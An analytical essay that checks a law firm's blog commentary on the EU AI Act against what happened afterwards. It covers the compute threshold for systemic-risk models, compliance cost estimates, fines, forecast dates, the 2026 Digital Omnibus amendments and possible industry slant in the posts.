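The February post doesn't explain how a developer can tell whether its model has systemic risk. The Act's definition, summarised in JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, refers to a model's reach and its foreseeable negative effects. In practice, the first test is the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals).

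Developers can estimate the figure with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the number of tokens raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it.

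Under Article 52, a provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of business users.

Spain's November draft had set the threshold at 10^26, ten times the final figure, and Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) reports that the last technical talks were mainly about the threshold. The lawyers already had the final figure when they wrote the post. Without it, a developer could not tell which of the post's two lists applied to its model, or that it might have two weeks to contact the Commission.

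### Incident reports and open-source models

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider will often learn of these only from its customers, so it needs contracts that require customers to pass on the information, and it needs staff who can judge that information quickly. Covington's 2021 post had described incident reporting for high-risk systems. A reader of both posts would have concluded that model developers had no such duty.

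Article 53(2) exempts developers from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. Allen & Overy's *EU AI Act key changes in the recently leaked text* described all of this using the text leaked in January.

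Covington's omission could have led open-source developers to prepare documents that the law did not require. It could also have led companies building on open models to expect documentation from the developers, and to discover only when planning their own compliance that the developers did not have to supply it.

### The AI Office and the rules now

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models. The December 2023 post describes its role well, quoting the Commission on enforcement, codes of practice and the classification of models with systemic risk. The February post omits the office and mentions only national market surveillance authorities, in its passage on high-risk systems. *EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* (Harrington, March 2024) gives the start date of the GPAI rules and then says that member states will appoint authorities to oversee the Act. A reader who had missed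 the December post could easily have thought that national authorities supervise GPAI models.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* (2025). Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Office published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, two months late because of disagreements among those involved. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary.

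*AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), on Inside Global Tech, summarises the Code and fills several of the gaps left in 2024. It explains the copyright opt-outs, links the duties to the points of Article 53(1) and covers incident reporting. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers. Its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, who must set out in advance which risks they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model. The post also notes what the drafters cut, such as a commitment to check training data that a signatory had not itself crawled from the web. It still describes models with systemic risk only by their capabilities, without the compute threshold.

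The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But following it gives providers no presumption of conformity, and they can show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, warned that the Code and the Commission's guidelines could suppress advanced AI in Europe, according to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*.

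The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower compute figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission then consulted on the copyright duties until 9 January 2026.

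During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules, and the AI Office promised to spend that year treating signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Under the Act, the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, an extension that the February 2024 post reported correctly.

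## Costs, fines, dates and point of view, checked against the outcome

### The 10 percent estimate

The posts contain only one estimate of what the Act would cost a company. In the opening of the May 2021 post, Covington's lawyers wrote that the proposal would impose "significant administrative costs" of around 10 percent of a high-risk system's underlying value, counting compliance, oversight and verification. They did not show the calculation. Bildt, Malmström and Szewczyk repeated the figure in the October 2023 essay for Covington, writing that the costs "may add up to 10 percent".

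The cost figures come from the explanatory memorandum, the introduction that the European Commission attaches to a proposal. The Commission estimated three costs for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000.

| Cost | Who pays | Amount | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the requirements | Supplier, for each system | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verification | Supplier | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
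| Human oversight | User, every year | €5,000–8,000 | 2.9–4.7% |
| All three | Both | €14,000–22,500 | 8.2–13.2% |

The midpoint of the total is 10.7 percent, so "around 10 percent" is a fair summary. But the total includes three costs, and no single company would normally pay them all. A supplier's own share is 5.3 to 8.5 percent. Even that range is too high for most suppliers of Annex III systems, who can check their own compliance. The European Commission explained in its impact assessment that the verification figure is the price of a review by an outside body, which only remote biometric identification systems and some regulated products would need. The supplier of a hiring tool would face compliance costs of about 4 percent.

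Ten percent may be too low for the customer, because oversight costs recur every year and come to €25,000 to €40,000 over five years. Adding the supplier's costs brings the total to 20 to 32 percent of the system's price.

The wording is imprecise in other ways too. "Value" should be "development cost", which the Commission's €170,000 represents. A tool that cost that much to build might earn millions, but its owner would not have to spend a tenth of those earnings on compliance. The Commission also uses "administrative" only for paperwork and similar duties to provide information, while much of the 10 percent covers substantive work such as human oversight. If "up to 10 percent" in the 2023 essay means a ceiling, it is wrong, because the three costs can reach 13 percent in the first year.

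The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives rounded figures of 4–5 percent for compliance and 2–5 percent for verification, and the upper ends also add up to 10 percent. The lawyers probably did not calculate it this way, since they listed oversight among the costs.

### The €31 billion dispute

The best-known argument over the Commission's figures began with a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. It estimated that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

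CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had apparently applied a 17 percent figure from the Commission's cost study to all AI spending in Europe. The same researchers had produced that study. The 17 percent was for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements, and the costs fell mainly on high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total.

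The impact assessment shows where a figure of that size comes from. Its maximum costs per system are:

- €2,763 for data
- €4,390 for documentation
- €3,627 for information to users
- €10,733 for robustness and accuracy
- €7,764 for human oversight

These add up to €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000. The Commission left robustness and accuracy out of its main estimate because a competent company would test whether its product works even without the law. It treated oversight as the user's cost, and cut the remaining €10,780 by about a third to account for work companies already do, which gave the €6,000–7,000 in the memorandum.

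CEPS was right about the total cost. If one system in ten is high-risk, Mueller's estimate of €10.9 billion falls to about €1.1 billion, before allowing for existing good practice. The Commission estimated €100 million to €500 million.

Mueller had a better point about small companies. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how they design and test products. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving this cost out of the impact assessment by saying that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. A start-up might well have none, and setting them up would then cost more than the average AI system in the Commission's calculation.

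Haataja and Bryson, who belonged to neither of these camps, critiqued the Commission's analysis in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* They also discussed the Center, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist".

The 10 percent figure that Covington's lawyers published is far closer to the Commission's numbers than the €31 billion figure, which they did not use. But they left out the condition that matters most to a small client, that the company already has a quality management system.

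### Fines

Covington's lawyers wrote in a May 2021 post that fines would range "from 2-6% of worldwide annual turnover". This wording suggests a 2 percent minimum, but the proposal set three maximums and no minimum. The post also leaves out the fixed amounts. Arthur Cox's *The EU’s New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a briefing by an Irish law firm, gives the top fine as €30 million or 6 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 million in turnover, 6 percent is €600,000, so the maximum would have been €30 million.

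| Violation | Proposal, 2021 | Covington's December 2023 post | Article 99 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1.5% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The December figures match the law except for the 1.5 percent, which is 1 percent in the law. The text was not yet public, so Covington's lawyers took all the figures from the Commission's press release and cited it. They copied the 1.5 percent correctly, so either the press release was wrong or the drafters changed the figure in the following weeks. For a company with €1 billion in turnover, the change lowers the maximum fine from €15 million to €10 million.

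The lawyers could have corrected the December figure in the February 2024 post, when they had the approved text, or in the July post, when they had the published Act. Neither post gives any amounts, so the December figure is the last one in the series.

None of these posts mentions the rule that helps small companies most. Under Article 99(6), the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. A company with €20 million in turnover that breaks an ordinary high-risk duty therefore faces at most €600,000, not the €15 million that the December post would suggest. A separate provision, Article 101, allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

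### Forecasts and events

As the opening section described, most of the blog's forecasts for legislative steps gave dates that were slightly too early. The table adds its forecasts of when duties would start, which matter more to companies.

| Post | What the authors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Providers' duties apply two years after entry into force | True of most duties in the adopted Act, but high-risk duties now start later |
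| February 2023 | Parliament settles its position by March 2023 | 14 June 2023 |
| February 2023 | Duties likely to apply after three years, under the Council's text | Two years for most duties in the adopted Act |
| March 2023 | Trilogues could start as early as April 2023 | 14 June 2023 |
| March 2023 | Adoption before the end of 2023 | Political deal on 9 December 2023, adoption on 21 May 2024 |
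| October 2023 | Trilogues end within a couple of months | 9 December 2023 |
| February 2024 | Plenary vote in April 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | Council approval in April 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
| July 2024 | Guidelines on the definition of AI and on the bans within six months | February 2025 |
| July 2024 | High-risk duties from 2 August 2026 | Now 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Inside Privacy's errors in predicting dates did little harm. It hedged with "as early as April" and gave no firm date for the trilogues, and no company had to do anything on the day of a vote.

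The July 2024 post contains a more serious mistake. Covington's lawyers wrote that the obligations on high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026, with exceptions only for systems already on the market. But the Act gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2027. Inside Global Tech had reported that extra year correctly in February. A device maker who read only the July post would have planned for a deadline a year too early, which costs money but is safer than planning for one too late.

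The October 2023 essay confuses the date the Act enters into force with the date it applies. Bildt and colleagues wrote that the Act, once adopted, would "enter into force across the EU two to three years later". A regulation enters into force when it becomes law, in this case 20 days after publication, and its duties apply later. The two or three years were the waiting periods before application in the Commission's and Council's texts, as Inside Privacy had explained that February. The May 2021 post also describes both steps correctly, so the mistake was not firm-wide.

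The distinction matters in practice because the deadlines run from entry into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans applied six months later. A reader relying on the essay might have expected no binding rules until 2026 or 2027, but the essay was written two months before the December deal set the six-month date for the bans.

### The Digital Omnibus

The August 2026 date in the July post was correct for Annex III systems when the lawyers wrote it, but the law later changed. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The high-risk duties would otherwise have started six days later.

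The Omnibus is now law, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said they postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they had the standards that explain how to do so.

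The delay also enlarges an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. An employer's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules permanently. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The July post describes this exemption but gives the old cut-off of August 2026.

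Other changes affect points that the posts covered:

- AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.
- The simplified quality management system, previously only for companies with fewer than ten employees, is open to all small and medium-sized companies. This goes some way towards meeting Mueller's objection.
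- "Small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, also get the lower of the two maximum fines, except for breaking a ban.
- The AI Office gains power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover to force a company to cooperate.

The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act but also added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The transparency rules started on 2 August 2026, as the July post had forecast, although providers of generative AI systems already on sale had four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

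The amendments put Covington's 2024 posts out of date on high-risk deadlines. The firm's blog covered those amendments in a separate series on the Omnibus package, when they were still a European Commission proposal.

### The case that Europe put control before capability

Most of the posts only report what a draft contained, but the October 2023 essay by Bildt, Malmström and Szewczyk makes an argument. They wrote that "some viewed" the 2021 proposal as putting the cart before the horse, with Europe trying to "excel at stop signs rather than producing cars". They added, as their own view, that the real contest in AI was between the United States and China, and that Europe lagged well behind. They concluded more mildly that policymakers should balance control with capability, and risk with innovation.

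Nearly everyone Covington cited was wary of strict EU regulation. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, had suggested that EU rules could hamper AI's development. France's digital minister thought Parliament's draft too strict, and President Macron had pledged more than €7 billion for AI research and development. More than 150 European chief executives and technology experts had warned that the Act might go too far. Covington also mentioned a letter in which members of the US Congress complained to President Biden about the effect of EU digital policy on American firms.

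The essay quotes nobody who wanted the Act to be stricter. It reports a French minister's criticism of Parliament's text but quotes none of the members who wrote it, such as Brando Benifei, whom a European Parliament briefing lists as the member in charge of the bill. It also leaves out consumer and digital rights groups. The parliamentary briefing covers calls from stakeholders and experts for broader bans, stronger enforcement and better redress for people harmed by AI. In the Commission's consultation before the proposal, almost no civil society organisations and only 2 percent of academic and research institutions thought existing law was sufficient. Most large businesses also found it insufficient, which readers would not expect from the essay's list of unhappy executives.

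Supporters of stricter rules had a reasonable case. People who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm often cannot find out how it reached its result, so they struggle to use the rights they already have. Voluntary labels do little for them, because a careless company can choose not to apply for one. The Commission's impact assessment gives the example of recruitment software that might be profitable only if its maker doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women. The Commission argued that the right not to suffer discrimination should take priority, even if that made the software unprofitable.

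The Commission also had an economic answer to the essay. Foreign companies selling in the EU would have to meet the same requirements, but European companies selling only abroad would be exempt, so the Act gave developers little reason to leave. Clear rules might also make customers trust AI more and be more willing to buy it, though this was more a hope than a finding. The Commission admitted that investors might prefer AI products outside the high-risk rules.

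The essay's evidence shows that Europe was behind, but not that regulation was the reason. No duty under the Act applied in 2023, so the Act can hardly have caused a gap that already existed. It could still have widened the gap later, and the Omnibus offers some support for this, since the EU's own legislators conceded in it that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". But they blamed late standards and late national preparations, and a less strict law could have had the same delays.

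### Clients, lobbying and slant

Covington is open about whom it works for. According to the firm's author notes, Peets has worked closely with many of the best-known technology companies for more than two decades, and her practice includes "legislative advocacy", which means trying to influence laws. Harrington advises "frontier model providers", the developers of the most capable models, on their duties under the Act. Mark Young, who co-wrote the May 2021 and March 2024 posts, offers "strategic advice and advocacy" on changes to EU and UK technology law. Bildt advises clients in the firm's public policy and government affairs practice, and the essay says the firm's teams "contribute to the discussion around AI policy in Europe".

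None of this proves that Covington lobbied on the AI Act, and the notes do not name the technology clients. Readers can check the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their clients and spending. The notes also suggest other loyalties. Cooper has served on an advisory board for the campaign group Privacy International, Drake gives free advice to human rights charities, and Harrington represents journalists without charge.

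The commentary shows some signs of playing up the law's burdens, as might be expected from a firm with these clients. The 2021 post puts the 10 percent estimate in its introduction, after the word "Notably", with none of the Commission's caveats. The essay repeats the estimate two years later, amid criticism of the Act. Some omissions, including the lower fines for small companies and the exemption for open-source models, also make the law look harsher than it is.

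But the lawyers also left out some burdens, such as incident reporting for the most capable models and the registration of exempted systems, which a writer trying to alarm clients would have included. They also reported provisions that mainly protect the public. The March 2023 post quotes a draft duty to consult workers' representatives and obtain employees' consent before using high-risk AI at work. The December post has a separate entry on people's right to complain and to receive explanations, and the longest entry in the February 2024 post is on the fundamental rights impact assessment. When three governments tried to remove the rules for foundation models in November 2023, the blog published nothing about it, although that would have been the obvious time to campaign.

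The summaries look more hurried than slanted, since their mistakes go in both directions. The essay does lean towards industry, mainly in whom it quotes. The 10 percent figure is the only example of the same emphasis in an ordinary summary.
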